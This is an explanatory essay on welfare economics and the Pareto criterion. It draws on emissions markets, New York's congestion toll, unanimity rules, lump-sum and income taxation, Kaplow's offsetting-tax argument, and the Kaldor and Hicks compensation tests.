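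According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, Sen noted that people would not generally find his rule attractive. Allan Gibbard then showed that any rule of this kind gives each member of some group a *liberum veto*, named after the right of any single member of the old Polish parliament to block a law. Society can never rank one outcome strictly above another if any member of the group prefers the other. Under Sen's rule the group is the whole population, so one factory owner who would lose £1 from cleaner air can prevent society from ranking it above smoke.

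### Who gets the permits

Among real disputes, those over emissions markets come closest to the factory town, because a government that creates permits has to give or sell them to someone. When the European Union's market opened in 2005, national governments gave companies nearly all their permits for free. Power companies still raised electricity prices, because burning coal now used up a permit that they could have sold. Their customers lost and their shareholders gained, much as buyers and firms do under the free-permit plan.

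Since 2013 most power companies in the EU have had to buy their permits at auction, so the money goes to governments. A given cap allows the same total emissions whether governments sell the permits or give them away, so the change was mainly about who should own something valuable. The American market in sulphur dioxide permits also began by giving them away. In 1990 Congress divided them largely according to how much fuel each power plant had burned in the past, after much bargaining over exceptions for particular states and companies.

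The allocation of free permits can also affect efficiency. If a power station loses its free permits when it closes, its owners have a reason to keep it open even when closing it would be cheaper. But two allocations that avoid this problem can still differ by billions of euros in what they give to shareholders, customers and taxpayers, and the Pareto criterion does not rank them.

### New York's congestion charge

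New York City has charged drivers to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street since January 2025. Most cars pay $9 a day at peak times and $2.25 overnight. *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025) describes who pays what. Trucks and buses pay up to $21.60, while each taxi trip costs 75 cents and each ride-hailing trip $1.50. Low-income drivers can get half off after their first ten trips in a month. The revenue goes to public transport.

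The toll is close to a textbook Pigouvian tax, since each car slows the others down. In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) used Google Maps data to compare New York with other large American cities. They estimate that the toll raised average speeds in the zone by 15 per cent in the first four months and by 10 per cent after that. Drives into the zone became 3.7 per cent faster and drives out of it 6.2 per cent faster. Trips that never touched the zone became 0.4 to 1.9 per cent faster, because roads across the region carry some traffic on its way to Manhattan. These untolled trips are so numerous that their small gains make up most of the total effect on drivers' welfare.

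Other measures of speed look less favourable. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) notes that the city's yellow-taxi indicator has fallen to 6.5 miles per hour, its lowest recorded level, whereas state figures show speeds rising by 4 per cent in 2025. Both are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes in the city could explain the results. The Google Maps study estimates what would have happened without the toll, so it is better evidence of the toll's effect.

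By a rough calculation, the average commuter who pays the toll is likely to lose. The average drive into the zone took 36 minutes before the toll. If the drive home takes as long, the average commuter now saves a little over three minutes a day. That is worth $9 only to someone who values their time at about $160 an hour, unless the revenue buys them something else they want. Someone who switches to the subway to avoid the toll probably loses too, because they could have taken the subway before and chose to drive. Some drivers gain, however. The MTA, which runs the city's public transport, says that some save as much as 15 minutes each way, and many people would pay $9 to save half an hour.

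Public transport passengers gain most obviously from the net revenue from congestion pricing, which exceeded $550 million in the first year. Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026), in *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, find that ambulances also reach patients sooner, which helps people who may never drive into Manhattan. But a city report found virtually no statistically significant change in air pollution after one year, according to Spangler (2026), in *After 1 year, congestion pricing in Manhattan did not significantly improve air*, and Cook and colleagues found no detectable effect on fine particles.

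The evidence on income is mixed. Cook and colleagues report that richer and poorer neighbourhoods share broadly in the higher speeds. Joseph, Gibbs and colleagues (2026), in *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities*, used mobile-phone data and found no significant change in total visits to Manhattan, but visits from the lowest-income neighbourhoods fell by 4.3 per cent, while visits from higher-income ones did not change. Both findings can be true, since roads can become faster for everyone who still drives while some people stop coming. A count of visits doesn't measure how much those people lost, because some may have found a shop just as good near home.

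Ren, Ji and Chow (2025), in *Distributional welfare impacts and compensatory transit strategies under NYC congestion pricing*, modelled the cost of making places harder to reach at about $240 million a year, well below the $450 million in net revenue that the MTA had projected. The losses fall mostly on Upper Manhattan, Brooklyn and Hudson County, New Jersey, especially on travellers who can't easily switch to public transport or go somewhere else.

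A fare subsidy of about $136 million a year would offset the total loss to city residents, as would cutting the average wait for public transport by about half a minute. Ren and colleagues estimate that ensuring every group and county gained would require both waits one to two minutes shorter and a subsidy of roughly $100 million to $300 million a year. They call that outcome Pareto improving, but it is so only for groups. A group can gain on average while a night-shift worker in it, who lives far from a station and has to drive, still loses.

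Without compensation like this, the toll and the old free roads are Pareto-incomparable, which helps explain why the toll took so long to arrive. The economist William Vickrey proposed charging drivers in Manhattan in the 1950s. Congress blocked one plan in 1977, and another failed in the state Assembly in 2008. Governor Kathy Hochul paused the current scheme in June 2024 and revived it that November at $9 instead of the $15 the MTA's board had approved. Opponents filed at least ten lawsuits while the policy was under development. Law360's *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing* reports that a federal appeals court ruled against two suburban counties that had argued the toll was discriminatory.

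Part of the dispute was about facts, though. Opponents predicted that traffic would move to other roads, and most economists in a survey before the launch were unsure whether traffic would increase just outside the zone. Evidence can settle such questions. In Stockholm, support for a similar charge rose from 36 per cent before it began to 66 per cent a year later. *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC* (Nessen, 2026) reports that even the US government, which had tried to end New York's toll, is now offering $100 million in traffic grants that other cities can use for such schemes. Better information can show that a policy has fewer losers than people feared, but it doesn't determine how much the remaining losses should count.

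### What people care about in a tax

Stefanie Stantcheva, an economist at Harvard, surveyed large samples of Americans about income and estate taxes for *Understanding Tax Policy* (2021). She asked how they thought the taxes worked and whether they supported them. Their support depended much more on whether they thought a tax was fair and who they thought would benefit than on whether they thought it would harm the economy.

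That could mean that people who already like a tax also call it fair. Stantcheva therefore showed randomly chosen respondents short videos about taxes. A video about who gains and who loses increased support for more progressive taxes, while one about how taxes change people's behaviour, and what that costs the economy, had little effect. A video explaining both still increased support.

These are survey opinions, and people may think harder about economic costs when their own jobs are at stake. Even so, the experiment suggests that most arguments about taxes would continue even if economists agreed on how inefficient each tax is. Many respondents cared mainly about distribution, which the Pareto criterion does not address.

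### Policies that pay for themselves

Not every policy creates losers. In *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies*, Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2020) examined 133 changes to American taxes and spending over half a century. For each, they divided the estimated amount recipients would be willing to pay for the benefit by the policy's net cost to the government. The net cost includes later effects on the budget, such as the extra tax people pay if a policy helps them earn more. A cash payment that changes nobody's behaviour has a ratio of 1, because it costs the government $1 to give someone $1.

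Some policies end up costing the government nothing. Four large expansions of health insurance for children returned an average of $1.78 to the government for each dollar spent, because the children grew up to pay more tax and needed less support. Three of the four repaid their whole cost. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser count a policy that repays its cost as a Pareto improvement if everyone who receives the benefit values it, because recipients gain and nobody else has to pay in the long run.

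The phrase "in the long run" matters because a taxpayer who helps fund a child's health care may die before that child starts paying tax, so the government might have to borrow to avoid making anyone worse off. And if a dollar of spending brings back $1.78, the criterion does not settle who should get the extra 78 cents, just as it did not settle who should get the town's £600.

Most policies for adults scored between 0.5 and 2 and did not pay for themselves. Suppose one programme scores 2 and another scores 1. Moving money from the second to the first can give people in the first $2 for every $1 it takes from people in the second. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser note that whether this is desirable depends on how much one cares about each group. A policy with a low score, such as support for disabled children and their families, may still be worth having.

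It can also be hard to find out whether anyone loses. Researchers ran 27 large randomised trials of American welfare reforms, involving more than 100,000 families. The reforms offered help with finding work but cut benefits for people who broke the new rules. The trials measured the effects on employment and public budgets, yet Hendren and Sprung-Keyser could not tell from them whether the families were better or worse off overall. Other estimates are too uncertain to settle the question. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser's best estimate is that the 1981 cut in the top rate of income tax from 70 to 50 per cent paid for itself, but the evidence is also consistent with the cut giving taxpayers only one dollar of benefit for each dollar it cost the government.

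The study shows that it is worth looking for Pareto improvements, particularly in spending on poor children. A government can adopt such a policy without deciding whose welfare matters more, so the criterion settles more than its harshest critics allow. But in the same study, most spending on adults still requires a judgement about distribution.

### Good deals that governments don't make

Politicians do not always adopt reforms that seem to help some people and harm nobody. Stiglitz's plan for public dams failed, and he describes several other such reforms that also failed. For example, American rules kept the price of milk above its competitive level, which was especially hard on poor children. The government could have ended the rules and paid dairy farmers enough to leave them better off. Farmers preferred high prices because direct payments are easier for voters to see and for later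 governments to cut. A single large payment would have removed that risk, but farmers could then have taken the money and lobbied to bring the old rules back.

Another example is Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste. Stiglitz cites a study which found that 12 per cent of insurers' spending on the programme went on clean-up and 80 per cent on legal costs. The Clinton administration negotiated a reform with environmentalists, businesses and insurers, and a House committee approved it by 40 votes to 3. By Stiglitz's account, Senator Bob Dole blocked it to deny the president a victory before the 1994 elections. When Republicans won Congress, businesses held out for better terms and ended up with no reform.

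The factory town could get stuck in the same way. If residents insist on the £800 they would gain from the dividend, and firms insist on the £250 they would gain from free permits, buyers would have to lose £950 to satisfy both. While they argue, output stays at 40 and the town keeps losing £100. Disagreement about distribution can therefore prevent a government from making an efficiency gain that everyone knows is available.

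Stiglitz's simplified pension scheme for small businesses passed easily, and the US Treasury introduced bonds that protect savers from inflation in 1997, after long resistance. But many of his examples of failed reforms were only "near-Pareto improvements", which benefit almost everyone and hurt a small group. Reforming air traffic control would have made the owners of corporate jets pay more, and reducing lawsuits would have hurt lawyers. Most people would accept those losses, as Stiglitz does, but accepting them requires an interpersonal comparison, such as judging that the lawyers' losses matter less than everyone else's gains.

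### A veto for everyone

The Pareto criterion does not itself support leaving things as they are. It ranks the unregulated market no higher than the residents' dividend. The existing situation gains an advantage only if a government adds a rule against any change that isn't a Pareto improvement, which in effect gives everyone a veto.

Which changes the rule allows depends on where people start. Suppose the residents had begun with a right to clean air and the factories were closed. Compared with the unregulated market, residents would be £800 better off, while buyers and firms would each be £800 worse off. From this starting point, the residents' dividend would harm nobody. Buyers and firms would gain £450 each, and the £600 would exactly compensate residents for the smoke from 30 units. Everyone would accept the shared gain if they started from the unregulated market, but here it would leave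 residents £750 worse off. The choice of starting point also matters in New York. A driver who objects to losing $9 assumes a right to enter Manhattan free, but a bus passenger could object just as reasonably to the time she loses when drivers don't pay.

The best-known defence of unanimity comes from Knut Wicksell, who worried that majorities would make other people pay for what the majority wanted. In 1896 he proposed that parliament should vote on each item of public spending together with the taxes to fund it, and approve the package only if nearly everyone agreed. Suppose the £20,000 flood barrier is now worth £30 to only 501 of the 1,000 households and nothing to the other 499, so its total value is £15,030. If every household pays £20, the 501 gain £10 each and vote to build the barrier although it is worth less than it costs, whereas a unanimity rule would let the other households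 block it.

The rule also encourages people to look for better ways of sharing costs. If half the households each value the barrier at £60 and the rest value it at nothing, its total value is £30,000 and the town should build it. Charging every household £20 would harm half the town, but charging £40 to only the households that benefit would harm nobody. Wicksell accepted slightly less than full unanimity because a single voter could otherwise block a good project or demand a large payment for agreeing.

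The American economist James Buchanan developed Wicksell's idea into a general theory of politics. He argued that economists can't observe whether a change makes everyone better off, so the only real test is whether people agree to it. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), he and Gordon Tullock required unanimity for the constitution rather than for everyday laws. People who don't know which side they will be on in future disputes might all agree to decide most of them by majority vote, because getting everyone's consent each time would take too much time and effort. They might still want stronger protection for their most important rights. Stiglitz also cites Buchanan's view that a constitution commits later governments by making some policies harder to reverse, but adds that such obstacles can block useful reforms when circumstances change.

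Buchanan argued that people have to begin from where they are, and that anyone who imposes a better distribution without consent is substituting their own values for other people's. He did not claim that the existing distribution was just. His argument is a serious one against giving officials unlimited power to redistribute. It is less convincing as a reason to let people veto any change that would reduce their existing advantages, because refusing to act also imposes a result on people who never agreed to it, such as the residents exposed to the smoke.

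Wicksell wrote that justice in taxation presupposes justice in the existing distribution of property and income, and he did not think people should be able to use the unanimity rule to protect wealth they had no just claim to. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, Parliament paid £20 million to the slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. Under a strict unanimity rule, the owners could have blocked abolition or demanded such a payment for agreeing to it. The Pareto criterion cannot show that they had no right to the payment, because it provides no way to judge the starting point.

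## Whether redistribution can be separated from efficiency

If the initial distribution of what people own is unjust, a government could change it and then let people trade. According to the *second welfare theorem*, a government can use this approach to make any Pareto-efficient allocation a competitive equilibrium under certain conditions.

Suppose again that Ana starts with (11, 7) and Ben with (1, 5). Left alone, they trade at one fish per loaf and end up with (9, 9) and (3, 3). A government that prefers equal shares can move six loaves from Ana to Ben, leaving them with (5, 7) and (7, 5). Ana then sells Ben a fish for a loaf, and each has (6, 6). Taking six fish from her, or three loaves and three fish, would give the same result, because in each case her wealth falls from 18 to 12.

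Controlling the price works less well. If the government capped the price of a loaf at half a fish to help Ben, Ana would keep her bread, since a loaf is worth about 0.64 fish to her at (11, 7). Ben's score would stay at 5, while free trade would have raised it to 9. A cap of 0.9 fish would raise his score to about 9.3, but Ana would sell less bread than he wants to buy, so they would miss some gains from trade.

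### Finding the prices

The theorem's main condition is *convexity*. For consumers, this means that anyone who likes two bundles equally also likes any mixture of them at least as much. For firms, it means that any mixture of two possible production plans is possible too, which rules out economies of scale.

The proof depends on finding prices at which nobody can afford anything better than their bundle in the chosen allocation. For example, the chosen allocation might give Ana and Ben (6, 6) each, so that each scores 36.

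1. List every total stock of loaves and fish that Ana and Ben could divide so that one scores more than 36 and the other at least 36.
2. The actual stock of 12 loaves and 12 fish is not on the list. If it were, a Pareto improvement would be possible, and the allocation would not be efficient.
3. On a graph of loaves against fish, the listed stocks form a region. Convex preferences guarantee that its boundary has no dents, so a straight line can pass through the point (12, 12) with the whole region on one side.
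4. The slope of the line gives the prices. Here the line joins all the stocks that contain 24 items, so a loaf costs one fish, and every listed stock costs more than 24.
5. Suppose Ana could find a bundle she preferred for 12 or less. Together with Ben's (6, 6), it would make a listed stock that cost no more than 24, which is impossible. The same applies to Ben.

If each has wealth of 12, each will therefore choose (6, 6). In general, the line guarantees only that the listed stocks cost at least as much as the actual one, so the full proof needs a further assumption, such as that everyone could manage with slightly less than they have.

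Without convexity, there may be no prices at which people would choose a given efficient allocation. Suppose Ana cares only about whichever good she has more of. She has 6 loaves and no fish, and Ben has 6 loaves and 12 fish. This is efficient, because keeping Ana as well off takes six units of one good or the other, and Ben can't do better with what remains. With these holdings, Ben values a loaf at two fish, so he will want to trade at any other price. But at two fish per loaf, Ana would sell her six loaves for 12 fish and be better off. So no price makes both of them choose this allocation, however the government divides the endowments.

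Unusual tastes matter less in a large economy. With a thousand people like Ana and a thousand like Ben, half the Anas could have six loaves each and the other half six fish each. Each Ben would then have (9, 9), which he prefers to (6, 12), and at a price of one fish per loaf nobody would want to trade.

Economies of scale don't average out in this way when one firm can serve a whole market. If an extra crossing of a bridge costs nothing, the efficient toll is zero, and no profit-seeking firm would build the bridge. According to Blaug, the second theorem grew out of a debate about cases like this. In 1938 Harold Hotelling argued that natural monopolies should charge only marginal cost and that governments should cover their losses with taxes that don't affect behaviour. He thought taxes on land rent, inheritances and even income would qualify, and other economists immediately rebuked him.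 The modern theorem excludes natural monopolies that charge marginal cost, because a competitive firm would close rather than run at a loss.

### Transfers first, markets afterwards

Many economists have drawn the lesson from the theorem that governments should use transfers to fix the distribution and leave everything else to markets. In a 1997 textbook that Blaug quotes, Ross Starr concluded that governments need not provide housing, education, medical care or child care, because redistributing income should be enough. If transfers cost nothing, helping the poor would never justify a wasteful policy, because the government could always stop the waste, share out what it saved and leave everyone better off.

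The theorem doesn't help the government choose a distribution, and the government has to make that choice before it can work out how much of some things to produce. In the factory town, the efficient output could depend on how rich the residents were. The efficient cut in carbon emissions also depends on the distribution of wealth.

### Taxes that nobody can avoid

The policy lesson depends on *lump-sum transfers*, which are taxes or payments that a person cannot change by acting differently. Taking six loaves from Ana is a lump-sum tax because she owns them without having to make them. If she had to bake them and knew the government would take more than half, she might bake fewer.

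Taxing everyone the same amount is easy, but it doesn't move wealth from rich to poor. Blaug gives an example of a tax that treats people differently, a tax on those whose last names begin with a vowel, but he thinks no electorate would support it. To shift money from people who can earn a lot to people who can't, a tax has to depend on earning ability. Officials can't observe ability, and people have a reason to hide it if they expect it to raise their taxes. Traits that are harder to hide or change, such as age, are only a rough guide to who is well off.

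Stiglitz (2002) points out in *New perspectives on public finance* that lump-sum taxes would be efficient if a government had all the information about each individual and could tax each one differently. William Baumol, whom Blaug quotes, called the second theorem a "fairy tale" because he thought lump-sum transfers were impossible even in principle. Governments use transfers to correct a distribution they dislike, so people who expect to pay or receive them have a reason to change the behaviour that produced that distribution. A surprise levy on existing wealth would avoid this problem, but only if everyone believed that the government would never repeat it.

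### What a government can do when it sees only incomes

In 1971 the British economist James Mirrlees studied how a government should redistribute when it can see what people earn but not what they could earn. *A Unified Perspective on Efficiency, Redistribution, and Public Policy* (Kaplow 2020) describes this now-standard setting, in which people differ in earning ability and each decides how much to work given the tax schedule.

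Suppose that Ana can earn £40 an hour and Ben £20, and that working *h* hours costs each of them the equivalent of £*h*²/2 in effort and lost free time. Ana works 40 hours and earns £1,600, a gain of £800 after subtracting this cost. Ben works 20 hours and earns £400, a gain of £200. A government that knew their abilities could take £300 from Ana and give it to Ben, so that each gained £500.

If the government sees only people's incomes, it has to charge £300 to anyone who earns £1,600 and pay £300 to anyone who earns £400. Ana can then earn £400 in ten hours, at an effort cost of £50, and collect the payment. This gives her a net gain of £650, compared with £500 from working full time. She therefore cuts her hours, and nobody is left to pay the tax.

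The largest transfer that avoids this problem is £225, at which Ana gains £575 whether or not she copies Ben. To give Ben more, the government has to make low earnings less attractive to her. For example, it could pay £289 only to people who earn £240 or less. Ben then works 12 hours instead of 20, and Ana has nothing to gain by copying him.

| Policy | Ana gains | Ben gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
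| No transfers | £800 | £200 | £1,000 |
| £300 transfer based on ability | £500 | £500 | £1,000 |
| £225 transfer based on income | £575 | £425 | £1,000 |
| £289 for people earning £240 or less | £511 | £457 | £968 |
| 25 per cent tax on income, shared equally | £637.50 | £300 | £937.50 |
| 50 per cent tax on income, shared equally | £450 | £300 | £750 |

With lump-sum transfers, the government could divide the full £1,000 however it liked. With income taxes, it can transfer only up to £225 without reducing the total. Beyond that, the attainable frontier lies inside the ideal one, and no income tax can give Ben more than about £457. Small transfers don't reduce the total here only because nobody earns an amount between Ana's and Ben's. A real population has people at almost every income level, so nearly any redistributive tax discourages some work, and each extra pound for the poor tends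 to cost the rich more than a pound.

The £289 payment discourages Ben, but not Ana, from working. Mirrlees had similarly found that the tax rate on the very highest earnings should fall to zero. Stiglitz recalls that this at first seemed true of every Pareto-efficient tax system. It later turned out to hold only if the relative wages of skilled and unskilled workers never change, a condition he considers highly implausible. It can also fail when incomes have no upper limit.

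Redistribution doesn't always reduce total output. Stiglitz gives the example of a land reform that transfers land from a few landlords to their tenants. A tenant who owes part of each harvest to a landlord has less reason to work the land well than an owner does, so the reform can raise output. The landlords still lose, so the reform is not a Pareto improvement.

### Kaplow's offsetting tax

Kaplow (2004) gives the strongest defence of separating redistribution from efficiency in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Distribution and Labor Supply Distortion to Government Policy*. He accepts that income taxes discourage work, and proposes judging each new policy together with a change in income tax that cancels its effect on the distribution. This approach does not require lump-sum transfers based on ability.

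His simplest example is a public good that is worth $100 to everyone and costs $90 per person. The government raises everyone's tax by $90, and everyone gains $10. Since neither the benefit nor the tax depends on earnings, nobody has a reason to work more or less.

The same method works when richer people benefit more. Suppose everyone values extra policing at 1 per cent of their income, perhaps because people with higher incomes have more to lose to theft. The government raises everyone's tax by 1 per cent of their income. Someone who earns another $100 pays $1 more in tax but gets protection worth $1 more to them, so the reward for working is the same as before. If the tax raises more than the policing costs, the government can return the difference and make everyone better off.

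Kaplow's last example is a higher gasoline tax, which takes a larger share of income from poorer people, while the benefits of cleaner air and lighter traffic go mostly to richer people. Suppose a poorer driver pays $200 more in gasoline tax and gets benefits worth $150, after allowing for the cost of driving less. A richer driver pays $400 more and gets benefits worth $600. The government then cuts income tax by $50 at the poorer driver's income and raises it by $200 at the richer driver's. Both drivers are as well off as before, and the government has $600 in gasoline tax and a net $150 in income tax to share between them. It can't return quite all of this $750, because people who receive a rebate tend to work slightly less.

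In general, let *u*(*l*) be a person's utility from doing an amount of work *l* before the policy, and *u*°(*l*) their utility from the same work afterwards. Suppose the tax change is designed to lower utility by *t*(*l*) = *u*°(*l*) − *u*(*l*). With both the policy and the tax change in place, utility is *u*°(*l*) − *t*(*l*) = *u*(*l*), the same as before, so the best amount of work is also the same. Income tax still discourages work, but no more than it did before.

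*Do Distributional Concerns Justify Lower Environmental Taxes?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to small changes in the tax on a polluting good. If the government adjusts income tax so that each person's total tax bill stays the same, the change has almost no effect on anyone's private utility. Any extra revenue can then pay for an equal transfer to everyone, which makes the reform a Pareto improvement.

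Kaplow and Steven Shavell used the idea to argue that courts should not redistribute. Weisbach (2024), in *Redistribution with Political Constraints*, illustrates their argument with a rule that makes rich people pay twice the harm they cause in accidents and poor people half. The rich then take too much care and the poor too little. The government could instead make everyone pay for the actual harm and adjust taxes to keep people at each income as well off as before. This would waste fewer resources, and the government could use the savings to make at least one person better off.

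The argument assumes that people share the same preferences and that the amount they work does not affect how they trade off one good against another. Kaplow acknowledges that neither assumption holds exactly. Better parks and beaches make free time more attractive, so people may work less and pay less tax, which is a reason to provide somewhat fewer of them. A more pleasant city centre can have the opposite effect.

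Differences in taste are a more serious obstacle to a true Pareto improvement. If two people have the same income but only one enjoys parks, an income tax can't charge them different amounts for a new park. The park lover gains, and the person who would rather watch television may lose. Kaplow concedes that such differences usually make Pareto improvements impossible. The tax can still be adjusted to leave the average person at each income no worse off, as the proposed fare subsidies in New York would do for groups of travellers.

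Kaplow also applies the method to policies whose actual funding is redistributive. An analyst first judges the policy as if it were funded by a tax change that left the distribution unchanged, and then separately judges the move from that tax change to the actual one. Efficiency is enough to settle the first step, at least on Kaplow's assumptions. The second step isolates the distributional question, which still requires a judgement about who should have more.

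### Whether the offsetting taxes arrive

Kaplow's argument shows that a better package exists, but if the government adopts the efficient policy without the offsetting tax, some people may lose. Liscow made this objection in *Is Efficiency Biased?* (2018). Suppose a park costs $1 million, and residents would pay $2 million for one in a rich neighbourhood but $500,000 in a poor one. Even if the park would benefit both groups equally, a city that decides by willingness to pay builds it only in the rich neighbourhood. Unless the rich then pay more tax, they get a park partly at other people's expense.

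*Redistribution For Realists* (Liscow, 2022) reports that US federal transport guidelines valued an hour saved at $25 for bus passengers and $63 for air travellers, because air travellers earn more. This tends to direct spending towards the rich. In theory, the government could tax the air travellers' gains and use the money to make bus passengers better off too, but the officials who choose transport projects don't set taxes.

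In 2018 Liscow called it an open question how often governments make up for such effects, and he cited mixed evidence. When state courts ordered more spending on schools, which mostly helped the poor, governments did not offset the gains even decades later. But states appear to have paid for court-ordered prison spending by cutting programmes for people on low incomes. Even a full offset may come too late to help much. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, a dollar that arrives in ten years is worth 46 cents today.

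His later article gives a reason to expect taxes to redistribute too little. Many Americans regard their pre-tax income as theirs and resist giving it up, yet they support helping people with food, housing and transport. Liscow estimates that the tax code is only about one ninth as redistributive as it would need to be if it were the only means of redistribution. That figure depends on his view of how much redistribution would be best, so someone who wants less would find a smaller gap. He recommends modest redistribution in many areas of policy, because small departures from efficiency usually cause only small losses.

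Weisbach replies that taxes don't have to respond to each policy separately, as long as they respond to the combined effect of all of them. He finds the evidence "strongly suggestive" that they do, since American taxes and transfers have become markedly more progressive over several decades. He also warns that courts and agencies free to favour the poor could also favour the rich. If control passed back and forth between parties, their redistributive rules would partly cancel out, but the waste from each would add up.

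*A limited defense of efficiency against charges of incoherency and bias* raises the further objection that it makes little sense to call a policy biased towards the rich if the rich also pay for it. Liscow's argument allows for this, because it concerns policies whose costs fall on other people.

Weisbach's warning about redistributive rules is more persuasive than his evidence, especially when applied to courts. Taxes can become more progressive for many reasons, so the trend does not show that they compensated the people whom particular policies harmed. Neither point provides compensation for a bus passenger whose route loses funding to an airport this year.

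### Unused improvements in American taxes

A tax system can miss opportunities to make someone better off without making anyone worse off, even if redistribution always reduces efficiency to some extent. In the example with Ana and Ben, cutting the flat tax from 50 to 25 per cent leaves Ben's gain at £300 and raises Ana's by £187.50. *Pareto-Improving Tax Reforms and the Earned Income Tax Credit* (Bierbrauer, Boyer and Hansen, 2023) develops a test for such opportunities and applies it to the United States in the 1970s.

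They consider a slightly higher tax rate on a narrow band of incomes around *y*, so that everyone who earns more than that pays an extra $1. Let *R*(*y*) be the revenue this raises, averaged over the whole population. In the simplest version of their model:

*R*(*y*) = 1 − *F*(*y*) − *ε* *y* *f*(*y*) *T*′/(1 − *T*′)

Here *F*(*y*) is the share of people who earn less than *y*, so 1 − *F*(*y*) is what people above the band pay. The last term is the revenue the government loses because people in the band earn less. It is larger when the existing tax rate *T*′ is high, when many people have incomes close to *y*, which makes *f*(*y*) large, and when earnings respond strongly to taxes, which makes *ε* large. A Pareto improvement is available in any of three cases:

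- *R*(*y*) is below 0 at some income. Raising the rate there loses money, so cutting it would pay for itself.
- *R*(*y*) is above 1 at some income. Raising the rate there brings in more than $1 per person, enough to compensate everyone who pays more.
- *R*(*y*) is higher at one income than at some lower income. The government can cut the rate at the lower income and raise it at the higher one. People in between pay less, nobody pays more, and revenue rises.

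Bierbrauer and colleagues prove that if none of these holds, no small change to the tax schedule can be a Pareto improvement.

In 1974, American single parents lost welfare benefits as they earned more. At some incomes, the lost benefits and income tax together took well over 70 cents of each extra dollar. Using figures for single parents with two children in California, and allowing for people who stop working altogether, Bierbrauer and colleagues find that *R*(*y*) was negative between about $1,500 and $5,400, so tax cuts in that range would have paid for themselves.

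Congress introduced the Earned Income Tax Credit the next year. It paid working parents 10 cents for each dollar they earned up to $4,000. Above that, the credit fell by 10 cents for each extra dollar, reaching zero at $8,000. No eligible parent paid more tax. But on the study's main assumptions the credit cost the government money, which somebody else had to provide, so it was not a Pareto improvement. The best reform would have cut tax rates on incomes between $1,246 and $5,748 and raised them between $5,748 and $10,250. In 1979 Congress extended the credit to higher incomes, which was a move in a Pareto-improving direction.

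The possible gains were modest. For each percentage point by which the best reform changed tax rates, the government could have given every single parent an extra $12.60, or about $71 in 2021 money. For single people without children, the figure was about one cent. The results also depend on how strongly people respond to taxes. The 1975 credit would have paid for itself if parents' decisions about whether to work had been considerably more sensitive to pay than the study assumes. The finding that some improvement was possible is more robust, since it holds even if taxes have no effect on whether parents work.

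### Pairing a tariff cut with a tax reform

Economists often defend free trade by arguing that it increases total output by enough to compensate the people it harms. Jacquet and Lehmann (2025), in *Generalized Production Efficiency*, work out when a tax system can deliver that compensation. Suppose a tariff cut raises output but lowers wages and increases the return on capital. A government that taxes labour and capital income separately, as Scandinavian countries do, can cut the tax on wages and raise the tax on capital income until people keep as much from each hour of work and each pound of savings as they did before. Everyone then works and saves the same amount and is as well off as before, and the government has the extra output to share out. Jacquet and Lehmann show that this works even if the existing taxes are badly designed and some markets are not competitive.

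The method fails when the tariff cut changes the wages of different kinds of workers by different proportions. Suppose it lowers the unskilled wage from £16 to £15 an hour and raises the skilled wage from £28 to £30. After the cut, an unskilled worker who works 40 hours earns £600 and needs £40 to make up for the lower wage. A skilled worker who works 20 hours also earns £600, but would have to pay £40 to cancel the gain. A single tax schedule for wages has to treat both workers the same because they earn the same amount, so it cannot offset both changes.

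The problem may be smaller in the long run if workers can move freely between the two kinds of job. But Jacquet and Lehmann acknowledge that many countries' tax systems are too inflexible to make the necessary adjustments. A government in that position has to weigh the extra output against the losses of the workers it can't compensate.

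## Whether it is enough that winners could compensate losers

When a government can't compensate everyone a policy harms, it can still apply the *compensation test* that Kaldor proposed in 1939. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they pay anything. Kaldor applied the test to the repeal of the Corn Laws, and he regarded whether to compensate the landlords as a political decision.

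### Three compensation tests

Hicks soon proposed a variant, and in 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky combined the two. For a change from state A to state B:

- Kaldor's test approves the change if transfers in B could produce a Pareto improvement on A.
- Hicks's test approves it if no transfers in A could produce a Pareto improvement on B. In other words, the losers could not afford to pay the winners to give up the change.
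- Scitovsky's test approves it only if both of the others do.

Every Pareto improvement passes Kaldor's test, because nobody needs compensating. But the test also ranks many outcomes that are Pareto-incomparable. Suppose Ana again has (10, 2) and Ben has (2, 10). Ben would refuse a move that gives Ana (9, 9) and him (3, 3). The move passes Kaldor's test, because Ana could then give Ben three loaves and three fish, leaving each of them with (6, 6), which both prefer to their starting bundles. It also passes Hicks's test. The new allocation is efficient, so no other way of sharing the 12 loaves and 12 fish would be a Pareto improvement on it.

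By the same reasoning, a change from the same starting point to an outcome where Ana has everything and Ben has nothing passes all three tests. It passes because Ana could give Ben half, and because her owning everything is efficient.

The tests still can't rank efficient divisions of the same goods. If Ana and Ben each have (6, 6), giving Ana everything fails Kaldor's test, because no transfer afterwards could make one of them better off than before the change without leaving the other worse off. Moving from Ana owning everything to equal shares fails for the same reason. Both changes pass Hicks's test, so it can't rank the two divisions either, and both fail Scitovsky's.

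The same problem arises in the factory town. All three plans for the £600 pass Kaldor's test against the unregulated market, since each brings the town a net gain of £100. But switching from the residents' dividend to the shared gain would bring buyers and firms £750 and cost residents £750. The winners could compensate the losers only by giving up their whole gain, so the test gives no reason to switch.

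### Approving a change and its reversal

Kaldor's test can also contradict itself. In the table below, the first number in each pair is Ana's utility and the second is Ben's.

| State | Utilities without transfers | Utilities that transfers could produce |
|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 3) | (3, 5) |
| B | (2, 4) | (7, 3.5) |

Moving from A (6, 3) to B (2, 4) harms Ana and helps Ben. The move passes Kaldor's test because transfers in B could produce (7, 3.5), which both of them prefer to A. Moving back also passes, because transfers in A could produce (3, 5), which both prefer to B. A government that followed the test would therefore never settle on either state.

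A reversal can happen when A has more of the goods Ben likes and B has more of the goods Ana likes, but in each state most of the goods belong to the other person. It can't happen when utility is transferable through money, because the test then favors the state with the larger surplus, whichever state is the starting point. Large policies change what an economy produces and people's wealth, so they carry a greater risk of reversal than small ones.

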